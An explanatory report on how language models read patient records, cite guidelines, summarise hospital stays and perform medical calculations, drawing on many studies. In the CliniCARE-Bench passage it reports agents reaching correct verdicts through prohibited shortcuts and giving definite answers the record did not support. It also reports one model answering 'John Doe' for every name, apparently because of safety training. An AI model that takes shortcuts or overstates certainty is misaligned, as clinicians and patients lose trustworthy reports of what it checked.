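Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how well a model reads records. On one set of questions about patients' records, AlMannaa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, chose the right option 58% of the time without seeing any notes and 91% of the time with all of them. When it had to write the answer itself, it scored close to zero without notes.

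Stronger models make reading errors too. When asked about a patient's latest urinary tract infection, Claude Opus 4.7 mixed up separate admissions and missed the culture report, which named the bacterium and the antibiotics that would work against it. The report was in the context window, and the model found it when semantic search reduced the record to the most relevant documents. The difficulty was repeated text and unclear dates, so a larger window would not have helped.

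#### The confident "not documented"

The model may answer that our patient has "no documented history of bleeding" because the notes explicitly rule out earlier bleeding, because they never mention it, because the software did not load the relevant note, or because the model overlooked that note. The physician reads the same sentence in each case, but only an explicit denial in the notes is evidence that the patient has not bled.

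*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents recognise when a patient's record cannot settle a question. In each of 750 cases from real hospital records, an agent investigates a question such as whether staff followed a protocol, and answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The 16 systems tested chose the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. All of them gave a definite answer that the record did not support more often than they withheld one that it did. Several models produced the reference verdicts and clinicians checked a subset, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct.

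The agent also sometimes reached a correct verdict without a sound search. When Chatrath and colleagues gave credit only for correct verdicts reached without prohibited shortcuts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points. A hospital could reduce the danger by having the software state what it searched. A physician who reads "No mention of bleeding in 40 notes from 2021 to 2026" at least knows that the software has not checked the older notes.

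### Looking up a statement and recognising a clinical fact

"What is her latest creatinine?" has a literal answer somewhere in the record, but "Has she had a kidney injury?" may not. A model that is excellent at finding words can fail on the second question in at least three situations. Her creatinine may have doubled in two days without anyone writing "kidney injury". A note may say "no sign of kidney injury", which contains the right words but means the opposite. Or the injury may be eight years old and long resolved, yet still appear in every note since because staff copied the old list of diagnoses forward.

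Researchers at Lausanne University Hospital tested the same six open models on both kinds of retrieval in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026). The models have 8 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. The researchers used real patient documents in French.

The literal test used 500 discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words. Half of them contained two planted sentences some distance apart, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", and the models had to give the dinosaur's colour. In the clinical test, the models had to find immune-related adverse events in 400 discharge letters from the cancer department. These events are side effects of cancer drugs that activate the immune system, which may then attack the patient's own bowel, skin or other organs. In a third test, on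 3,687 documents, the models had to identify personal data such as names, dates and telephone numbers, which a hospital must remove before sharing a text.

| Model | Planted sentences (F1) | Immune-related adverse events (F1) | Personal data (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.998 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 0.997 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Falcon 3, 10B | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
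| Meditron 3, 8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Meditron 3 Phi-4, 14B | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | not tested | not tested | 0.94 |

Llama 3.1 ranked first on the planted sentences, with an F1 of 99.81%, and next to last on the adverse events. The planted sentences are easy to find because nothing else in the letter is about dinosaurs. A cancer patient's letter may mention the bowel several times, and the model has to decide whether any of those mentions describes inflammation that the drug caused. Results also differed by organ, with Phi-4 scoring 0.67 for inflammation of the pancreas and 0.11 for neurological complications.

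The low scores for personal data are harder to explain. Five of the six models scored zero on names, and the smaller Meditron model answered "John Doe" for every document. The researchers suspect that safety training taught it to avoid real names. No model scored above 0.06 on telephone numbers, although three scored about 0.9 on either dates or times. Telephone numbers are not hard to recognise, so the models probably failed partly because of how they followed the instructions or formatted their output. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller type of language model, reached 0.94 after training on 3,010 annotated documents from the same hospital, whereas the general models got no examples. A hospital with annotated data therefore has a better option for this job, but the comparison does not show that large language models are incapable of it.

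The Lausanne researchers also tested models on harder tasks. For summaries of discharge letters, the best text-overlap score was 0.169, on a version of ROUGE that penalises excess length. For decision support, three clinicians rated the models' proposed diagnoses and treatments for ten neurology patients, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion.

These results are weak evidence of how the large models that other hospitals use would perform. The three graphics cards each had 24 GB of memory and could not process the compact number format that some of the models use. The researchers converted those models to a bulkier format and moved parts of them into ordinary memory. This makes a model slow but should not make its answers worse, so the old hardware matters mainly because it ruled out larger models. The six models were also several generations behind by the time the study appeared,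 and they had no examples, search or other tools. The difference in performance between tasks is more convincing than any single score, because it appears within the same models.

### The Scout trial at Duke

Scout uses much larger models, from OpenAI's GPT family. One model plans the search and sends parts of it to helpers, each of which handles one kind of data, such as notes or laboratory values. Each helper passes on the identifier of every item it uses, so the final answer can link each claim to its source. When the source is a note, an "evidence card" shows the user the relevant lines.

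Gao and colleagues compared Scout with the ordinary record system in a randomised crossover trial. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed forms for ten patients, such as a summary of tumour type, stage and earlier treatment for a cancer meeting. They used Scout for five patients and only the record system for the other five, in random order. Senior physicians scored the forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which had been completed with Scout.

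The typical time per patient, including waiting for the software and checking its answer, fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, a reduction of 37.6%. Accuracy averaged 8.28 with Scout and 8.08 without. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that Scout was no more than 0.5 points worse. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.20 to 0.61, so Scout met that standard. Completeness rose by 0.84 points. The omissions in BRIE are less striking given that people searching a record by hand miss things too, but BRIE has no score for physicians doing the same search.

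Participants could correct Scout's output before handing it in, so the trial measures a clinician working with Scout, not Scout alone. Each specialty had only two to six participants, and the physicians who scored the forms had also designed the tasks. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, even though the blinded scores were no worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves.

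#### When the automated judge is wrong

The Duke team also ran an automated check similar to VeriFact on Scout's unedited answers for the 70 patients. A judge model, GPT-4.1, flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. The team then checked every claim in five of the answers by hand. The judge had accepted 170 claims, all correctly. It had flagged 17 others, but the chart supported 11 of them. Sometimes the judge had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and sometimes it had rejected a fair paraphrase.

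That leaves six problems in 187 claims, or 3%, compared with the 9% the judge reported. Two of the six claims were true but lacked a proper citation. Most of the others either relied on information that later notes contradicted or put a symptom in the wrong category. Five answers are too few to establish an error rate, but enough to cast doubt on hallucination rates that nobody has checked by hand. The judge may well be useful for screening, since it missed no false claims in this sample.

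### Finding evidence in the medical literature

Answering a question from the literature takes the same steps, but the collection is much larger and often contains nothing that fits the patient. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each step for 100 real patient queries and 100 cases in the style of the US licensing exam. The software searched research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, then gave the 16 best passages to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, the small model also used in the Lausanne study.

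Only 22% of the passages were relevant. The 16 passages for each question together covered an average of 33% of the statements a correct answer needed, and 26% for the exam cases. The models then selected poorly from these passages. Only 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it used 49% of the relevant passages available. The figures for Llama 3.1 were 43% and 28%.

RAG made the answers slightly worse. Factual accuracy fell by up to 6% for GPT-4o, and completeness fell by more than 5% for Llama 3.1. Experts agreed only moderately on what was factually correct, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the same expert judged all four answers to each question, so disagreement between experts is less likely to explain the drop. A likely reason is that the models' training already covered much of what an exam case requires, so relevant passages could improve the answers less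 than irrelevant ones could harm them. RAG could easily improve answers about a drug approved after a model's training ended.

Kim and colleagues improved the answers with two simple changes, having the software rewrite the query before searching and remove irrelevant passages afterwards. On two sets of difficult exam questions, accuracy rose by 12% and 8.2% for Llama 3.1 and by 3.4% and 6.6% for GPT-4o. The study used older models and one search engine, so these percentages do not apply to current products. The results do show that adding a literature search does not guarantee a better answer.

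#### Whether the citation supports the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, is about something else, or supports only part of the claim. Estimated failure rates vary widely with the definition of failure. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which covers research tools in general, mentions rates of 11% to 57% for hallucinated citations in commercial models. In medicine, an audit called SourceCheckup found that at least half of a model's responses were not fully supported by the web sources it cited.

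Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who summarise that audit in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave current models a stricter task. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word supporting quotation. Software checked whether the quotation appeared in the guideline, and a judge model decided whether it supported the whole claim. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims.

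| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported after a further search of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted its sources, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention the twelfth week. A physician would still have to open the guideline to confirm the timing, although the quotation was meant to make that unnecessary.

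The last column shows that most such details were in the text the model had read, but it had quoted too little of it. Across all 14 models, the judge found only two quotations that contradicted the claim. Long sentences explain part of the gap between models, but Claude Opus 5 also scored below GPT-5.4 on short sentences. Telling the models to quote support for every part of a claim raised most models' scores but did not close the gap.

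In 40 of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a genuine quotation, it made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, as when "should" becomes "must". This is more serious than a missing detail, and a busy reader who sees a real quotation beside the claim may not notice it.

Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to the best case, because every question had an answer in the guidelines and the search covered only four documents. Letting a model choose sections based on short summaries worked better than keyword or semantic search. Kim and colleagues' software, by contrast, had to search a vast, mixed collection. A hospital that wants reliable answers about its own treatment rules may therefore do better with a small, current set of guidelines than with a search of everything published. Someone has to keep that set up to date, because a quotation from a withdrawn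 guideline would pass every check in Zhang and colleagues' test.

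## Summarisation: condensing a record without adding or losing facts

To summarise our 80-year-old patient's record, software first has to find the relevant notes, so retrieval failures can carry over into the summary. The model then has to decide which facts to keep. Published error rates range from about one sentence in 70 to nearly half of all summaries, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Several studies nevertheless find that clinicians rate models' summaries at least as highly as their colleagues'. One reason is that busy physicians' summaries also have many faults.

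### Four steps and the errors they produce

A summary takes four steps: selecting sources, compressing them, putting events in order and choosing words. A model may do the last three in a single pass, but each step has its own typical errors. In the examples below, our patient had a stomach bleed some years ago while she was taking aspirin.

| Step | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting sources | Omission | The software loads only this year's notes, so the summary does not mention the bleed |
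| Compressing | Omission or inaccuracy | "Stop aspirin for two weeks" becomes "stopped aspirin" |
| Ordering events | Wrong time order | The summary puts the bleed before she started aspirin, so the drug no longer looks like a possible cause |
| Choosing words | Hallucination or inaccuracy | "PE normal", meaning a normal physical examination, becomes a history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs |

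Selection is difficult because the facts are scattered. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, they appear in admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes and test results, and about 80% of the data in health records is free text. A program can collect every creatinine value by its label, but it can't find the reason for stopping a drug this way because the reason has no label.

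Rewriting a record in a way that omits fewer facts can also add more unsupported ones. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared the facts in clinical notes with those in versions rewritten by language models. When a Llama model rewrote notes of more than 2,000 words, about 90% of the facts in its versions were correct, but it kept only 31% of the facts in the originals. Cutting the notes into pieces and rewriting each piece raised the share kept to 79% and lowered the share correct to 87%. Because the rewritten notes also contained more facts, 297 on average instead of 101, the number of unsupported facts rose from about 10 per note to about 39.

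A second model kept 72% of the facts in long notes without splitting them, so the choice of model also matters. These were rewrites, which should keep everything, whereas a summary should drop most of the record, but the trade-off is similar. A tool that summarises our patient's history year by year and joins the results will keep more of it but have more chances to get something wrong.

Factual errors in summaries often concern time. For *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a Mistral model graded 103 summaries, and the researchers then reviewed the 23 that scored below full marks for faithfulness. Most of these involved a failure to follow instructions, and the factual errors were mainly about time. Staff often write "yesterday" or "day 3 after surgery" in clinical notes instead of a date, so the summarising model has to infer when something happened.

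Wording errors often begin with shorthand. In the rewritten notes, the most common problem was misread clinical context, followed by errors in measurements, such as a blood pressure rewritten as a breathing rate. The models also invented names and dates that were missing from the notes. This ranking is rough because one researcher compiled it from sample outputs. In a trial at a children's emergency department, physicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, according to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*.

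### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose a model writes of our patient, "She had a stomach bleed while taking aspirin, no longer takes it, and has had stable kidney function since." A checker such as VeriFact would split this into four atomic claims.

| Claim | What the search finds in her notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She had a stomach bleed | "Melaena, bleeding ulcer at endoscopy" | Supported |
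| She was taking aspirin at the time | "On aspirin 75 mg" | Supported |
| She no longer takes aspirin | "Restarted aspirin after two weeks" | Not supported |
| Her kidney function has been stable since | Nothing relevant | Not addressed |

Two of the four claims are unsupported, a rate of 50%. If the checker judged whole sentences, the rate would be 100%. The last claim could still be true, since her laboratory values may be stored as structured data outside the notes.

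Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by a model and some by the original clinicians. Three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement, which is too slow for any hospital to do routinely. For the model's summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final verdict on 88.8% of atomic claims, about as often as the clinicians agreed with one another. On whole sentences, VeriFact's agreement was higher than the clinicians', at 92.7% against 84.7%.

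Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the tool. The final verdict came mostly from a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with another clinician. VeriFact's figures also come from the best of many settings that the team tried on the same data.

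#### Where automated checkers err

A checker can miss evidence if its search returns too few facts. Checking a claim that our patient's kidney function is stable, for example, might require years of results. The number of facts the search returned affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most the team's hardware allowed.

VeriFact can also treat missing information as a contradiction. In the earlier example of the man with a bile duct infection, it labelled his heart muscle disease "not supported", although the facts it had found did not mention the disease. Merging the two negative verdicts raises agreement with clinicians, but a physician then can't tell whether to correct the statement or look for its source.

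Splitting a summary into separate claims can create new errors. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, which together showed no acute heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. The splitter turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection, though that test doesn't examine the eye.

A checker that requires literal support will also flag sound inferences. If our patient's notes give her age, weight and creatinine, a summary can reasonably mention reduced kidney function even if the notes don't. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticises earlier studies, some of which reported hallucination rates of 15% to 35%, for ignoring such clinical reasoning. The criticism is fair, but readers can't tell an inference from a documented diagnosis unless the summary labels it as an inference.

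Even a checker that reads the notes perfectly can miss errors in them. VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true, including an old misdiagnosis that staff later corrected, so a summary that repeats the mistake may pass. Physicians' edits also make checking harder, because physicians add what they learned at the bedside, which may not be in the notes. On summaries written by clinicians, VeriFact's agreement on atomic claims was only 79.2%, even with the two negative verdicts merged. Hospitals that check summaries automatically should therefore do so before physicians edit them.

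### Epic's inpatient summaries at Mount Sinai

Most studies test a system that researchers built for the purpose. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues instead evaluated a commercial tool at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system in New York. The tool comes from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool produced 706 summaries during 445 encounters and used on average 5.8% of the available notes.

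The low share is not necessarily a fault, although Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a tool that analyses recent data and highlights important updates. If our patient has 400 notes, 5.8% is about 23, which may be plenty for a physician who saw her yesterday but is a poor basis for someone meeting her for the first time. Epic does offer summaries for first meetings. *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as promising "the full story for new patients".

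To measure accuracy, the team built a detector that splits summaries into individual claims and checks them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on only five, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations.

The validation is weaker than the 96.95% suggests. At a hallucination rate of 11.79%, about 35 of the 295 claims would be hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged anything would match the physicians' labels on about 88% of claims. The detector's labels differed from the physicians' on nine claims. Assuming the same error rate on other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be between about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, and about 15%, if all nine were missed hallucinations. This range is still too narrow, because five summaries cannot represent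 the patients of seven hospitals.

Most of the claims flagged by the automated judge in Duke's Scout study turned out to be fine, which is another reason for caution. Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, but unchecked flags can't show that. The average summary had 60 claims and seven flags. If two-thirds of those flags were false alarms, as in the small sample at Duke, there would still be two or three errors per summary.

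The tool was also inconsistent. Among 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning, so when the wording changed, the meaning also changed in about 92% of cases. This high rate may reflect a strict definition that counts one dropped detail as a change. Some changes would also be justified if staff added notes between the two versions. But a physician who sees the bleed in one version and not in the next can't tell what else has been left out.

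In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as scepticism. But a typical summary has several flagged claims, so the figure could just as well mean that clinicians trust the tool too much.

### From errors per sentence to errors per summary

Notes of single consultations look far more reliable. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a system that writes notes from consultations. They work for Tortus AI, the London company that developed it. Clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the set-up. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the system's hallucination rate was 1.47% and its omission rate 3.45%. Of the hallucinations,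 44% could affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

Results for GPT-4, a model from 2023, seem to contradict this. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) examined summaries of 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of error, while 42% contained a hallucination, 47% an omission and 10% an inaccuracy. For GPT-3.5, the previous model, 10% were free of error. The potential for harm was low, averaging 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

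These results are closer than they look, because one study counts sentences and the other counts summaries. If each of n statements is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each statement has a 1.5% chance of being hallucinated (p) and a summary has 30 statements (n), the chance of at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.985^30, or about 36%, not far from the 42% for GPT-4. For the same n, 42% corresponds to a p of about 1.8%. Counting only the significant hallucinations in consultation notes lowers p to about 0.65%, and the chance of at least one in 30 statements to about 18%.

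In practice, errors cluster in some summaries, because a model that misreads one date may misplace three events, and a complicated case gives it more opportunities to make mistakes. The formula treats errors as independent, so it overstates how many summaries contain at least one. The emergency department figures suggest some clustering. If the three types of error occurred independently, 28% of summaries (0.58 × 0.53 × 0.90) would have none of them, compared with the 33% observed.

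A newer system at Stanford had a very different mix of errors. In a ten-week pilot described by TechTarget, 11 hospital physicians received nightly draft summaries from MedAgentBrief, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest note, revised it with other notes in date order, cross-checked it and added citations. epocrates reports that among 100 summaries with detailed feedback, missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%. Physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of them. Stanford University (2026) describes errors as rare, which is much truer of the made-up content than of the missing information.

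| Summaries | Who checked | What the rate counts | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits, GPT-4 | Researchers | Summaries with at least one | 42% | 47% |
| Consultations, Tortus AI | Clinicians | Individual errors | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Hospital stays, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Treating physicians | Summaries with the problem | 2% | 25% |
| Hospital stays, Epic | Automated detector | Atomic claims flagged | 11.79% | – |

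Cross-checks, citations and a better model probably all helped reduce hallucinations at Stanford. But the physicians gave feedback during ordinary work, and on only 100 of 384 discharges. A line-by-line check would probably have found more hallucinations.

The formula does not reconcile the Epic figure with the others. With 60 claims per summary and a rate of 11.79%, practically every summary would contain an error. Atomic claims are also smaller than sentences, so the same mistakes should produce a lower rate per claim than per sentence, yet the Epic rate is higher. False alarms may explain part of the gap. The task may explain another part, because a consultation is one conversation, whereas a hospital record has many authors who repeat, correct and contradict one another.

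### Why omissions are harder to count and to notice

Omissions outnumber hallucinations in all three studies where people checked the summaries. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because what counts as an omission depends on the reader. A surgeon planning an operation needs to know about our patient's stomach bleed, while a physiotherapist treating her shoulder probably doesn't. So two careful reviewers can disagree about whether the same summary is complete.

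Omissions are also harder to express as a percentage than hallucinations. Hallucinations can be divided by the number of statements in the summary, but nobody can say how many relevant facts a record of several hundred pages contains. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* has clinicians list key facts in advance and checks whether each one appears in the summary. This gives a clear score, but only for facts the clinicians thought of. Counting every fact in the source, as in the study of rewritten notes, avoids the need for a list but counts a trivial omission, such as a lunch order, the same as a serious one, such as an allergy.

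A summary can be free of hallucinations but too short to be useful, as when it says only "She is 80". In the VeriFact study, the model's summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the clinicians' summaries. The model's summaries may have left out a great deal without this lowering their scores. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the omission rate and the summary length.

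Readers have much the same difficulty, because nothing in the summary shows that a bleed has been left out. In the emergency department study, omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint, while hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan. A reviewer with five minutes could therefore compare the examination and history with the original notes, and check every statement in the plan.

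### Comparisons with summaries by clinicians

Even with errors, a model's summary may be better than the one the next physician would otherwise get. In an early Stanford study, described in RTInsights' *Study: AI Outperforms Humans in Writing Medical Summaries*, ten physicians compared summaries by models and by people. They rated the best models' summaries as equivalent to the human ones in 45% of cases and better in 36%. The models summarised radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations, so they did not have to search a whole record.

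Discharge summaries are a harder test because they cover an entire hospital stay. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers liked the physicians' and the model's summaries of 100 stays equally and judged their quality comparable. But the model's summaries contained more errors and scored 0.84 for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.36 for the physicians'. The average error was about equally harmful in both, so the gap in harm scores came from the number of errors.

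*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians who did not know which was which found the model's summaries less complete, equally correct and more concise. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both, because the model's conciseness made up for its omissions. This makes the total a poor measure of safety, since a concise summary can still omit a diagnosis. Both of a summary's reviewers trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

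The most favourable result for models comes from a study described in Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. It covered 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries assessed them without knowing who or what had written each one. They would have signed 92% of the model's summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

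The model's summaries also seemed safer than the clinicians', though about a quarter still raised some concern. In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, Yesil (2026) reports that 26.2% of the model's summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

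Almost a third of the clinicians' summaries in London needed more than minor changes, which made them easy to outperform. In San Francisco, physicians made fewer errors than the model. Whether a model outperforms clinicians therefore depends on how good a hospital's existing summaries are, which each hospital can measure by having reviewers grade a sample. The London patients were also simpler cases than ours, with a median age of 46 and a median stay of three days. The long record of an 80-year-old contains more facts that a model could omit.

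Other trials are less favourable to models working alone. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial with simulated cases, documents written by the model alone scored lowest in most areas of quality, and those written by clinicians using the model scored highest. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), the model's drafts needed less editing than physicians' but contained more made-up content.

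GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, already more than two years old when the London results appeared in November 2026. Current models should do better, though they may not have improved equally on every kind of error. In BRIE, recent models answering questions from patients' records invented almost nothing but left out many facts. If summaries follow the same pattern, invented facts will become rare well before omissions do.

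## Calculation: scores, doses and formulas

A language model that works from memory often gets medical calculations wrong. When it is given the formula and uses code for the arithmetic, it gets about 87% right on the most widely used test. Accuracy drops sharply when the model must also find the patient's data and choose the right calculator.

### One formula, several ways to go wrong

A calculation has five steps: choosing the calculator and its version, extracting the values from the record, converting units, applying the rule, and rounding. To estimate how well our patient's kidneys clear a drug, a physician would typically use the Cockcroft–Gault equation:

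(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

Her values give (140 − 80) × 50 / (72 × 1.2) = 34.7, and multiplying by 0.85 gives 29.5 mL/min. A model that forgets the last factor moves her across the enoxaparin threshold of about 30 mL/min, and she may get the full dose although her kidneys clear the drug slowly. Other slips have different effects:

| What the model does | Estimate (mL/min) |
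|---|---|
| Follows the formula correctly | 29.5 |
| Leaves out the factor for women | 34.7 |
| Uses last year's creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL | 35.4 |
| Rounds to a whole number before checking the threshold | 30 |
| Uses CKD-EPI 2021, another kidney formula | 46 |
| Reads a creatinine of 106 µmol/L (the same as 1.2 mg/dL) as 106 mg/dL | 0.3 |

The largest error is probably the least dangerous, because nobody would believe a result of 0.3. A physician could easily accept 34.7 or 35.4.

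CKD-EPI is a valid formula, but it gives kidney function for a standard body size, and our patient is small. Even Cockcroft–Gault has variants, because some users enter the patient's ideal weight for her height if it is lower than her actual weight. If our patient is 150 cm tall, her ideal weight is about 43 kg and the estimate falls to 26. Two careful people can therefore get different answers unless someone specifies the version.

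Formulas also change over time. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of converting methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7. A methadone dose of 70 mg a day therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule and 329 mg under the current one. Some US states still publish the older rule.

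Scoring rules need less arithmetic and more reading. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is the LACE score, which estimates the risk of death or readmission after a hospital stay. A patient gets 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, a total of 11. The addition is easy, but missing one of the emergency visits in the notes makes the total wrong by a whole point, whereas a small error in our patient's weight changes her result only slightly.

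### MedCalc-Bench

Most published results come from MedCalc-Bench, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools released in 2024. It covers 55 popular calculators from the website MDCalc, of which 35 are equations and 20 are scoring rules. Each case pairs a patient description from a published case report with a question that names the calculator. The corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has 1,100 test cases, 20 for each calculator. The result of an equation counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while a score must match exactly.

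The 5% tolerance is too wide for some decisions. For our patient, the test would accept any answer from 28.0 to 31.0 mL/min. The threshold for her dose falls within that range, so a model could get full marks and still lead to the wrong prescription.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that the best score on MedHELM's leaderboard is 34.8% for models given the note and the question, but not the formula or any tools.

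Grading only the final answer can also hide mistakes in the steps before it. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a judge model check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted an answer as correct only if it passed all four checks. Under this grading, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. In one case, a model reached the right number through several invented steps.

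Not all of that drop reflects bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% tolerance with one of 0.005 for answers with two decimal places, so an imprecise logarithm could now cause a case to be marked wrong. On 46 questions, the judge agreed with experts about the extracted values only 78% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. Still, a physician who wants to check a result needs correct working, which a final-answer score doesn't measure.

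### Errors in the benchmark itself

Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 of the benchmark's calculator programs with their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. One program multiplied instead of dividing when it converted a unit. Another misspelt "liver disease", so it never added the points for that condition to a score of chronic illness. In a third, a mismatch between two variable names removed the points for chronic health problems from APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care. Some of these errors affected the reference answers, so a model that calculated the correct score for an affected patient would be marked wrong.

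A few items on the list are closer to updates than to errors. For example, Krohn-Grimberghe replaced one version of a liver score with a newer one. A model that used the older version would have applied a real formula, but not the one used for the new reference answer.

Language models also helped produce the benchmark's original reference answers. GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and the programs calculated the answers. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded a level that no living person could have. In another, the question called for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

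Ye and colleagues estimated how common such problems were in the original test of 1,047 cases. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each case, with web search and code but without the reference answer, and kept an answer when at least four runs agreed, or in some cases three. This produced 887 new answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were that the value could not be calculated from the note. Together, these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test.

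Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases, most of them without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. If the same share of originals were wrong among all 286 disputed cases, about 22% of the test would have faulty answers. The true figure could be lower, because the physicians saw the worst disagreements, or higher, because the 160 cases without a new answer were probably hard. Wang and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, had a clinician recheck the questionable ones, and removed only 108, or about 10%.

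Some cases have no single right answer. A case report may follow a patient for months, while the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score on admission, at the worst point or at discharge. The physicians mention this repeatedly in their comments. The same ambiguity arises in a hospital if someone asks for a patient's kidney function without giving a date.

Faulty reference answers made models look worse than they were. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models with web search and code in February 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. That increase may be somewhat overstated, because a language model with the same kinds of tools had produced most of the new answers, and a misreading it shared with the tested models would count as correct.

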